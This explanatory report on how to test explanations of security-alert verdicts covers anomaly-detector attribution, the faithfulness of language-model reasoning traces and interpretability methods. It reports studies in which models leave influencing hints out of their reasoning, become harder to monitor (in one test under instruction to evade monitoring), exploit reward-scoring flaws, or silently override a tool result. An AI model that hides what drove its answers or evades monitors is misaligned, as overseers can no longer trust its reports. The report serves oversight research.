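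*Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (2022) warns that standard attribution methods may explain why a model predicted a certain value, when an analyst needs to know why the actual value differed from it. Fung and colleagues had to use SHAP, LIME and a related tool called LEMNA in roughly this way, by explaining the prediction for the feature with the largest error.

At the moment of the alert, these methods did worse than the plain list of errors. On average, the manipulated feature ranked in the top 14% to 19% by error, compared with 19% to 22% with SHAP and 22% to 26% with gradients. LEMNA improved from about 24% to between 8% and 11% when its input began exactly when the attack did, but an analyst rarely knows that time. A combination of the plain errors, gradients and LEMNA did better than any single method. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series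 Anomaly Detection*, from April 2026, presents a newer method, but it still ranked none of the manipulated features in its top three for 14 of 36 attacks on the water-treatment plant.

### Finding the nearest normal example

A tool can show the analyst a similar input that the detector classifies as normal and list the differences, instead of scoring features. For the simple autoencoder, two such inputs are equally close to the one that raised the alert. One differs only in having fewer bytes, and the other only in having more packets. Either change would prevent the alert, but these examples don't show which number the attacker changed.

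The easiest way to get a normal example for comparison is to pick one from the training data. Han and colleagues found that this worked poorly, especially when the explanation could list only a few features, and that a little noise in the input could change which example was picked. Their tool instead searches for a new example that differs from the input in only a few features. When they replaced the listed features with the example's values, the detector classified many more of the alerts as normal than it did with other methods. This shows that the tool found the features that affected the detector's output, but not that the example could occur on a real network or that the alert was right.

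The tool also helped find a fault in the detector. The comparison showed that some of Kitsune's false alarms had enormous errors because features that should have been around 1 or 10 had values around 10²⁸. This pointed to a bug in the code that calculated the features. After the fix, false alarms fell from 1,556 to 79, while correct alerts fell by only 0.2%.

### When the explanations disagree

Researchers have long known that attribution methods disagree on security data. In 2019, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* recommended integrated gradients and a related method. But Fung and colleagues found integrated gradients no better than plain gradients for the industrial detectors, so a recommendation for one kind of model may not hold for another.

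*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison, but it covers classifiers trained on labelled attacks, not generative detectors. On four sets of network data, the average correlation between two feature rankings was only 0.26 to 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Some of these pairs also compared different models, but the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14 even when both explained the same network.

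El-Mahmoud and colleagues also show that a repeatable explanation can be fragile. LIME's altered copies may describe impossible traffic, such as a non-TCP connection with TCP settings. In six of 12 tests, standard LIME listed the same top features on every run. When they changed how LIME made the copies and corrected the impossible ones, the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575. They made both changes together, so the test can't separate their effects.

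Retraining can also make explanations disagree. Apicella and colleagues compared attributions only where two models had made the same prediction, and still found that the models often relied on different features. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally had the largest effect. They recommend reporting how often each feature ranks near the top across several trained models. If five copies of a detector all flag the 02:10 activity but the download size ranks highly in only two, the analyst has good evidence that the activity is unusual but much weaker evidence that the download size is the reason.

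## Testing the reasons a language model gives

A generative detector gives the analyst scores to interpret, whereas a language model gives written reasons for its verdict. For the 02:10 alert, it might write that the PowerShell command belongs to an approved software rollout. These reasons are generated text, like the verdict, so they can also change between runs, even though they read like a report of how the model decided.

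The order of the output also affects the reasons a model gives. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) instructs a triage model to return a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, a list of event numbers and a summary of at most two sentences, in that order. The model therefore writes the summary after its verdict has become part of the text it continues from. If chance produced "malicious" on a borderline alert, the model will probably give reasons for "malicious", such as the late hour and the encoded command. Asking for the reasons first avoids this, but the model may still leave out whatever decided the verdict.

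### Plausible, faithful and correct

A rationale is plausible if it convinces the reader, and correct if its claims are true and support the verdict. Faithfulness is a different property. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a model's written reasoning faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. The 02:10 alert shows how the three can come apart:

| Rationale for "benign" | What produced the verdict | Plausible | Faithful | Correct |
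|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An approved rollout covers this laptop" | The entry in the change register | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "An approved rollout covers this laptop" | The word "update" in the file name | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The file name contains 'update'" | The word "update" in the file name | Not to an experienced analyst | Yes | No, because an attacker can choose the name |
| "The laptop's owner started the download" | The word "update" in the file name | Yes | No | No |

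An analyst can judge whether a reason is plausible by reading it and whether it is correct by checking the logs, but neither check distinguishes the first row from the second. That requires changing the input and seeing what happens to the verdict.

### What an analyst gets to see

The shortest form of explanation is a justification of a sentence or two. It gives the analyst a few claims to check but leaves out most of the information the model processed.

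A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, so it can influence the verdict. Commercial providers often show customers only a summary. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons developers may withhold the full text: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information. The summary is also generated text, so if it doesn't mention the file name, the analyst can't tell whether the trace did.

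Cited log entries are easier to check because software can confirm that each one exists. If an entry exists, the model didn't invent it, but the entry still may not have affected the verdict.

A model's stated confidence is a number it writes, which is different from the probability it gives each token. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that either one can be reliable when the other isn't. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes a system that closes an alert when the verdict is "benign" and the stated confidence is at least 0.7, or 0.9 in a stricter configuration.

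### Do reasoning traces reveal what influenced the answer?

Researchers usually test a language model's stated reasons by asking it a question, then asking again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 by planting clues, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the clues shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned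 it, so a trace's length does not show that it is complete.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 downloadable reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions, and found that the rates at which they acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models were least likely to acknowledge a hint about their own previous answer (35.5%), and next least likely to acknowledge a professor's opinion (53.9%). Both hints have close equivalents in a SOC, where a ticket may contain an earlier verdict or a colleague's note that the alert "looks fine".

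These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. Searching for telltale phrases gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the remaining traces raised it to 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer gave 69.7%. One model fell from first place to seventh when the scoring method changed. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 74.8% and 94.8%, so its 39% in Anthropic's study can't serve as a baseline for judging whether models have improved since.

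A model's short answer reveals less than its reasoning trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. Only the trace contained such a word in 55.4% of cases, and neither text did in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint 819 times, and none of its answers contained one of these words. The method probably overstates how often traces acknowledge the hint, since the list includes common words such as "source" and "consistent", which can easily turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. Still, a SOC that saves only a two-sentence summary keeps the less informative text.

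### When the influence comes from a log

A SOC agent gets most of its evidence from tools, not from the analyst's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of information affects what a model's trace records. They gave 15 downloadable models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's views. This information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the views. The researchers then looked at the answers that followed the user's views and measured how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

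All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool, even though the text was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often for raw material than for a summary. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between the two channels for only seven models. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that gap by at most seven points.

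An agent receives a file name containing "update" as raw material from a tool, the combination disclosed least in the traces. But the experiment was about pleasing the user, not weighing evidence. A model may more often disclose that it used a log entry, since using log entries is the agent's job. Nobody has yet shown that the gap is as large for security evidence.

### Why the newest models may be harder to read

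Training is one likely cause of incomplete traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains that developers commonly reward reasoning models for correct final answers without checking whether the trace is a valid way to reach them. A model can therefore be rewarded even when its trace omits factors that influenced the answer, as long as the trace helps it get the answer right.

Much of the public evidence on the leading commercial models comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman reviewed the developers' disclosures up to October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that a monitor reading its traces is less able to detect misbehaviour. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its traces remained legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns,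 particularly about its most powerful models.

These reports are about monitoring for misconduct, so they don't show how often a triage rationale omits the deciding fact. OpenAI also notes that its findings came largely from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade monitoring. Its disclosure that Astra can complete many more tasks without writing a trace matters more to a SOC, because readers can expect to find less in a trace when the model depends on it less.

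### The case for reading the trace

A trace is much more informative when the model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. In the 02:10 case, a model may have to write out the decoded PowerShell command before it can work out what the command does, but it can notice "update" in a file name without writing anything out. A trace could therefore record the decoding accurately and still omit the detail that settled the verdict.

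Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced a model. They took cases where three small models had followed a hint without mentioning it, replaced the reasoning with three dots, and asked for the answer again. The answer changed in over 20% of cases in many set-ups, and in 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

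They also found that a hint omitted from one explanation can appear in another when the model is run again. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra runs hardly helped with hints hidden in metadata or visual marks.

This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning a fabrication, but it is less reassuring to someone who reads a single rationale. If each run has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent runs have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once, but a single rationale still omits it 87% of the time. And if the file name decided the verdict, a rationale that omits it leaves out what the analyst needs to know, even if the rest of the reasoning also had an effect.

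Traces can also continue after the model has reached its decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the point at which nine downloadable models internally settled on an answer with the point at which their traces reached it. Most often, when the two differed, the trace continued reasoning after the model had settled. The paper concludes that traces are an imperfect but not useless way to oversee a model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) similarly reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. A SOC therefore has good reason to read the trace when it is available, but a factor missing from the trace may still have affected the decision.

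### How often the reasons are correct in security work

Most studies of rationales in security test whether they are correct, not whether they are faithful. The results are best where the evidence is easy to see. In *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025), which covers phishing and other malicious web pages, experts rated 90% of a sample of explanations correct and sufficient, and about 2% incorrect. For log analysis, *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) used a language model to score explanations against descriptions of the real attacks, and the averages ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5, depending on the task. These scores cover only attack activity that the models had correctly found, so they leave out wrong verdicts, where a misleading rationale does the most harm.

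Explanations of software vulnerabilities are much less reliable, probably because the model has to follow a program through many steps. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ten models' explanations with expert-verified causes. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong cause. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless line and praised the faulty line as "good practice".

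Lu and colleagues also rewrote 100 small programs without changing what the programs did, for instance by renaming variables. With a basic prompt, the models' average score for finding the right cause fell from about 53 to 27 out of 100. When the prompt named the type of vulnerability, the score fell from 62 to 48. These models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have similar problems. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had experts read free-form explanations from four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Between 19% and 34% of each model's explanations relied on claims that nobody could verify from the code provided. Sonnet 5 also cited outside knowledge, such as a known vulnerability, in 44% of its explanations, and 61% of the claims it made this way were wrong.

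In a larger test, Hu and colleagues had six models record each step of their analysis in a set format, then checked the records for errors, mainly with fixed rules. Steps were missing or out of order in 39% of the records with correct verdicts and in the same share of those with incorrect verdicts, so a correct verdict did not indicate sound reasoning. However, some of the errors may have come from filling out a complicated form rather than from the analysis itself.

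*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025), an early study, came closer to testing faithfulness by measuring how well the words that influenced a small model's verdict matched those that influenced its explanation. The match was closer for two Llama models than for Wizard 7B, but the Llama models correctly identified only 40% and 30% of the phishing emails, compared with Wizard's 80%. Choosing a model for the faithfulness of its explanations could therefore mean missing more attacks.

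### Removing or changing the evidence

The security team can test a rationale that cites the change-register entry by removing the entry, as in the earlier test of the 02:10 alert. The team can also run a second test that keeps only the cited evidence. If the entry was the real reason, the verdict should change in the first test and stay the same in the second.

*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model labelled short records of network traffic "normal" or "critical", then responded to a second request by copying parts of the record to justify the label. Every copied part matched the record exactly. The label stayed the same in 95.64% of cases when only the copied parts were left, and changed in 73.15% when they were removed.

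These figures are encouraging, but the average combines very different results for different labels. Removing the cited evidence changed 95.27% of the "critical" labels but only 44.19% of the "normal" ones, probably because a record looks normal when nothing in it is suspicious, and removing a few ordinary details doesn't change that. The same is probably true of many "benign" verdicts in triage, which close alerts. The records also had only six fields, so removing three took away half the input. Kong and colleagues did not compare this with removing the same number of uncited fields.

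*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected cases in which a model got a problem wrong, then gave the right answer after a hint that its reasoning didn't mention. When the model tried the same problems again without the hint, it solved 59% of them, so many of the changes that seemed to come from the hint could have happened anyway. A security team that tests a model's reasons by changing the input should therefore also rerun the original input, and should run both versions several times.

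Changing a fact is often better than deleting it, since the model gets a complete input. For example, the team could move the rollout in the register to the previous week. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which proposes a similar check for money-laundering alerts, requires the decision, the rationale and the citations all to change accordingly. If the agent now escalates the 02:10 alert but still writes that an approved rollout covers it, the rationale no longer supports the decision.

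Asking the model what would change its verdict is a poor substitute for this test. Kong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to suggest one edit to each record that should reverse its label, but the edits reversed the label only 23.43% of the time.

### Changing a fact the rationale never mentions

Removing cited evidence can show that a stated reason mattered, but to find a reason the model left out, the team has to change something the rationale doesn't mention. For example, it could give the downloaded file a neutral name in the saved input and leave everything else alone. If the verdict changes from "benign" to "malicious" far more often than in reruns of the original input, the original name influenced the verdict. The team could also change the account name, the hour, and any earlier verdict or analyst's note. If none of these changes makes a difference, facts the team didn't test may still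 have influenced the verdict.

Two facts can also hide each other's influence. Suppose the verdict stays "benign" when the team removes only the register entry or only makes the file name neutral, but becomes "malicious" when it does both. Either fact alone was enough for a "benign" verdict, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

Comparing rationales from repeated runs can suggest which facts to test. If 18 of 20 runs return "benign", and nine of those cite the rollout, six the file name and three the lack of other alerts, the verdict is stable but the stated reasons vary. The team can then test those three facts by changing them separately and together. The variation doesn't prove that any of the rationales is unfaithful, because each could be an incomplete account of the same evidence. Even if all 20 rationales agreed, they could all omit the same influence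 on the verdict.

### Checking each claim against the logs

In the most practical test, the team splits the rationale into separate factual claims and looks for evidence for each one, without running the model again. "The command downloaded one file from the rollout server" contains at least three claims, about the action, the number of files and the server. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025) recommends the same check in malware analysis, where a model's summary of a program can sound right even when nothing in the code supports it.

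The team also has to check what input the model received. The triage system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* cuts the content of each event to 400 characters. PowerShell's encoding turns 150 characters of a command into 400, so the model would receive at most the first 150 characters of the command in encoded form. Any description of the rest in its rationale would be a guess, even if correct. Negative claims such as "no other machine ran this command" need special care because they depend on which machines the agent searched and whether the search worked.

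Asking a second language model in general terms to review the reasoning isn't enough. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a model that judged each explanation as a whole missed 86.8% of the cases in which fixed rules had found an error. In one case, it approved an analysis whose recorded steps contradicted the conclusion. Simple software can do much of the checking more reliably by confirming that the cited event exists, that it belongs to the right laptop, and that its time and values match the rationale.

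### Comparing stated confidence with accuracy

If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) asked three models how confident they were that code they had written was secure. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini. The models were consistently overconfident, and changing the temperature made no real difference. These are older models doing a different task, so a SOC needs to measure the gap for its own model and alerts.

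Instructions may not solve the problem. Tsegai and colleagues' prompt for one of their agents requires its confidence to reflect the evidence, "not how persuasive the arguments were". The request is sensible, but the confidence the model reports is still a generated number, and only a comparison with known outcomes can show what it means.

An overconfident model's confidence scores can still be useful for ranking its answers. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) distinguishes between whether confidence is calibrated, whether it helps to rank answers, and whether answers repeat. If verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right 80% of the time and verdicts with a confidence of 0.6 are right 55% of the time, the model is overconfident, but analysts should still review the 0.6 verdicts first because they are wrong more often.

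Calibration can also look excellent while the system misses many attacks. Suppose a SOC has 10,000 alerts, 20 of them from attacks, and the model closes 9,000 with a confidence of 0.95, including ten of the attacks. About 99.9% of those closures are correct, so its confidence even seems too low, but it has dismissed half the attacks. Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts would probably not reveal this. If analysts checked 300 and found no attacks, up to 1% of the closed alerts, or 90 of the 9,000, could still be attacks. Running the model on known attacks, as recommended earlier for stable verdicts, would expose the problem.

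### When an unfaithful rationale is still useful

An unfaithful rationale can still lead an analyst to a sound decision. For example, the file name may have produced the "benign" verdict, while the rationale cites an approved rollout that covers this laptop from 01:00 to 04:00 and a download that matches the approved installer. The analyst can check both claims, and if both are true, they justify closing the alert regardless of how the model reached its verdict. The decision then rests on checked evidence, which is also the idea behind systems that compute the verdict from checked claims.

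But a set of true claims can still be one-sided. Lu and colleagues classified the reasoning errors in their study and found that one of the most common was gathering supporting evidence while ignoring evidence against the conclusion. A rationale for the 02:10 alert could describe the rollout accurately but omit that the laptop contacted an unknown address two minutes later. The analyst therefore has to search for contrary evidence as well as check the claims.

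Checking the claims also justifies only the decision about this one alert. An analyst who has checked them can safely close tonight's alert without knowing that the file name produced the verdict, but a manager needs to know that before letting the agent close such alerts by itself.

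## Looking inside the model for the cause of a verdict

The tests in the previous section can miss a fact that nobody thinks to change. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies the numbers a model computes between reading the alert and giving its verdict.

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer builds on. Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, has 26 layers, each producing 2,304 numbers per token, so a 1,000-token alert produces about 60 million numbers. Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so nobody can tell what each number means just by looking at it.

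### Finding information with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. To find out whether a model represents the time of day of an alert, a team could record the model's activations on 1,000 daytime alerts and 1,000 night-time ones. The team would then train a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe correctly sorts new alerts, the activations contain the time of day in a form that is easy to extract.

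*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes checking such results by training a second probe on random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first may only have memorised its examples. But even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present in the model. A model that reads a timestamp will probably represent the hour whether or not the hour affects its verdict.

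### Changing activations to test for causes

To find out whether the model uses the information, the team can change the activations partway through a run and let the model finish. One method takes the probe's list of weights, w, and removes everything in the activations, h, that lies in that direction:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

In a two-dimensional example, h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0) give h′ = (0, 4), and the probe can no longer detect the time. If the verdict then changes from "malicious" to "benign", the time probably contributed to the original verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the time may still have mattered, because the model may store it in more than one place.

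Another method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. The team changes the time of the alert to 14:10, runs the model, saves the activations at one layer, and inserts them into a run with the original time. If the verdict changes, those activations carry information that the model uses. But damaging almost any part of a model can change its output, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with that of making the same change to randomly chosen parts of equal size.

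### Splitting activations into features

A probe finds only what the team is looking for, while a sparse autoencoder can turn up concepts that nobody thought of. It works like the autoencoders that detect unusual network traffic, except that its middle layer is much wider than the input and nearly all the values there are zero. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual training objective:

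loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here, x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and f is the long list in the middle. The first term penalises rebuilding errors, the second penalises using many values at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each position in f is a feature, which people label by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that connects such features to a classifier's mistakes. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, the tool shows a feature that responds to sports statistics, the topics the model confuses when that feature is active, and how the feature's strength relates to the probability of each topic. A SOC could use the same display to look for features that are often active when its model wrongly closes alerts about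 real attacks.

Labelling the features is the weak point. *DECODE* (2026) puts the typical number of features at 16,384 to 262,144, too many for people to inspect, so language models usually write the labels. These labels can be unfaithful, and the scores that are supposed to reveal bad labels also come from language models. Another problem, listed by Barez and colleagues, is that retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed can produce different features.

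The rebuilt activations also lose information. The team can measure this loss of information by running the model on them and seeing how much its average prediction error, or loss, rises. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.3 with the rebuilt activations, and rises to 5.0 when the team removes the activations. The features then preserve 90% of the layer's contribution, because (5.0 − 2.3) / (5.0 − 2.0) = 0.9.

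### Tracing influence from the input to the output

An attribution graph shows how features influence each other and the output on a single input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build one by first training a replacement model, in which features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder replace the original neurons. For each input, they then add correction terms, called error nodes, to make up the difference between the two models. They also keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

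With these parts fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so the software can calculate influence along whole paths. If a "night-time" feature supplies half the input to a "suspicious activity" feature, which supplies 40% of the input to the verdict, that path accounts for 20% of the influence on the verdict. The software adds up all the paths and drops the least important features, and a person groups the rest by meaning.

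*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, and the model then answered "Sacramento".

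Another experiment used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. One effect of the training was that the model tended to add an unrequested verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing features related to those flaws reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. In tests on a small 18-layer model, even the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The tests excluded tokens that the original got wrong or easily predicted.

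The error nodes correct such differences for one input, but nobody can interpret them. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, features accounted for about 61% of the influence and error nodes for the rest. A graph can also describe a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but each important path still needs its own test.

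The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so a graph might show that the timestamp affected the verdict on the 02:10 alert, but not why the model drew on the timestamp more than on the change-register entry. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

### Turning activations into text

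The logit lens is the simplest way to read activations as words. It applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show which token the model would choose if it stopped there. An analyst could use it to see at which layer "malicious" overtakes "benign", but not what caused the change.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations in whole paragraphs instead. They train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. A description earns a higher reward the more closely the second copy rebuilds the activation. The versions they tested captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

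In one of their examples, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this account. A triage agent in a SOC could similarly settle on "benign" after reading a file name and then ignore a search result that points to an attack.

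The descriptions need checking because they often contain false details. Broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The describing model samples at a temperature of 1, so the same activation can get a different description on a second run. To test whether a description captured something the model used, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in one description, turned the edit into a change in the activations, and checked whether the model's rhyme changed too. This worked only about half the time.

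*How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that claims about the model's internal processing are harder to check than claims about the input. If a description mentions dogs when the text is a recipe, it is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model was representing dogs.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related method, in which a model learns to answer questions about another model's activations. An analyst could ask whether the time of day influenced the verdict, but the question itself may suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their own oracles' scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case its answer would reveal no more than reading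 the alert would. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle may also be unable to report a concept that is present in the activations, so its failure to mention the file name would not rule it out as a cause.

The methods differ in how much access they need and what evidence can support their results:

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | How to check the result |
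|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | A prediction of one property | Test it on new examples and compare it with a probe trained on random labels |
| Activation changes | The ability to alter the model during a run | The effect on the output | Make the same change to random parts of equal size |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | A list of active features with labels | Measure the lost information, then suppress the features |
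| Attribution graph | The model's weights and a trained replacement model | A map of influence for one output token | Suppress or swap the features in the original model |
| Activation-to-text | Activations and a second model trained to describe them | A description or an answer | Compare it with the input, then confirm it with another method |

### Few applications to security so far

*Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026), the most detailed security example, examines how Gemma-2-2b classifies 472 C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. It compares the activity of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, on the two groups of functions. The five heads that differed most were all more active on safe code. The paper concludes that the model mainly recognises safe patterns, such as boundary checks, and reports a vulnerability when it finds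 none. An attacker might therefore fool the model by adding pointless checks, though the paper does not test this.

The researchers then disabled parts of the model and tested it on functions it had classified correctly when intact, so its baseline accuracy was 100% by design. Replacing the activations in layer 11 with averages reduced the share of vulnerable functions it detected to 6.0% and the share of safe functions it recognised to 64.9%. Disabling 20 selected neurons in layer 7 reduced these shares to 50.6% and 94.1%, respectively.

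These results are weaker than they look. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 vulnerable functions and 222 safe ones. If those were all the functions the model classified correctly, the model missed about two-thirds of the 236 vulnerable ones. The reported results also lack a comparison with 20 randomly chosen neurons.

When Al Atiiq and colleagues disabled one of the five heads that they say recognise safe patterns, the model still recognised 95.1% of the safe functions, but its detection of vulnerable ones fell to 61.5%. This conflicts with the paper's main conclusion, which implies that disabling such a head should make safe code look vulnerable. The experiments show that these parts of the model affect the verdict, but not that they work as the paper proposes.

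Other work is more preliminary or less closely related. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses probes and sparse-autoencoder features to detect malicious prompts, and finds that both can rely on quirks of the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to detect software bugs, and *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct.

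Explanations of phishing and malware verdicts usually come from outside the model. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* describes earlier work that used LIME, and *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) bases its written explanations on SHAP values. None of these studies traces a model's verdict on a SOC alert, and there appears to be no comparable work on log analysis.

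### What the tools could reveal about the 02:10 alert

Suppose a SOC runs its own model, which calls the 02:10 alert malicious. The logit for "malicious" is 1.0 higher than for "benign", which gives it a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1. In a hypothetical attribution graph, features related to the time of day add 1.4 to this gap, those related to the encoded command add 0.5, and those related to ordinary software installation subtract 0.9. The time of day therefore contributed almost three times as much to the gap as the command did.

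The SOC can test this by suppressing each group of features. If the effects add up, suppressing the time features leaves a gap of −0.4 and reduces the probability of "malicious" to 40%. Suppressing the command features leaves a gap of 0.5 and a probability of 62%. The SOC should also change the time in the alert to 14:10 and run the model again, which doesn't require access to its internals. The graph is mainly useful here for choosing which fact to change.

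A graph could be more useful when two facts hide each other's influence, as the file name and the change-register entry might, because it could show a path from each. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in the Dallas example, where one path led directly from Dallas to Austin and another went through Texas.

None of these tools could show that the rollout was approved, because approval is a fact about the organisation. An active feature labelled "approved software rollout" would show only that the model represents the activity that way. An attacker might activate the same feature by naming a file "approved_update". If the agent had no access to the change register, its activations can't contain the record of the approval, and someone still has to look it up.

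A graph also explains only the logits, so it could show why two verdicts were nearly tied but not why the random draw that followed produced the one the SOC received.

### Why analysts can't use them on every alert

The most basic obstacle is that a SOC using a commercial model through the provider's interface can't read or change the model's activations. The provider could run these tools itself, as Anthropic did before it released Claude Opus 4.6, but the SOC would have to rely on the provider's account of the results.

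The next obstacle for a SOC that runs its own model is the computing power and memory these methods need. The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues takes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so describing one for each token of a 10,000-token investigation would take five million tokens. They consider the method impractical for much longer text. Attribution graphs need a lot of memory, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits each one to the 7,500 most influential features partly for this reason. Probes need far fewer resources, but each one covers only the property it has learned to predict.

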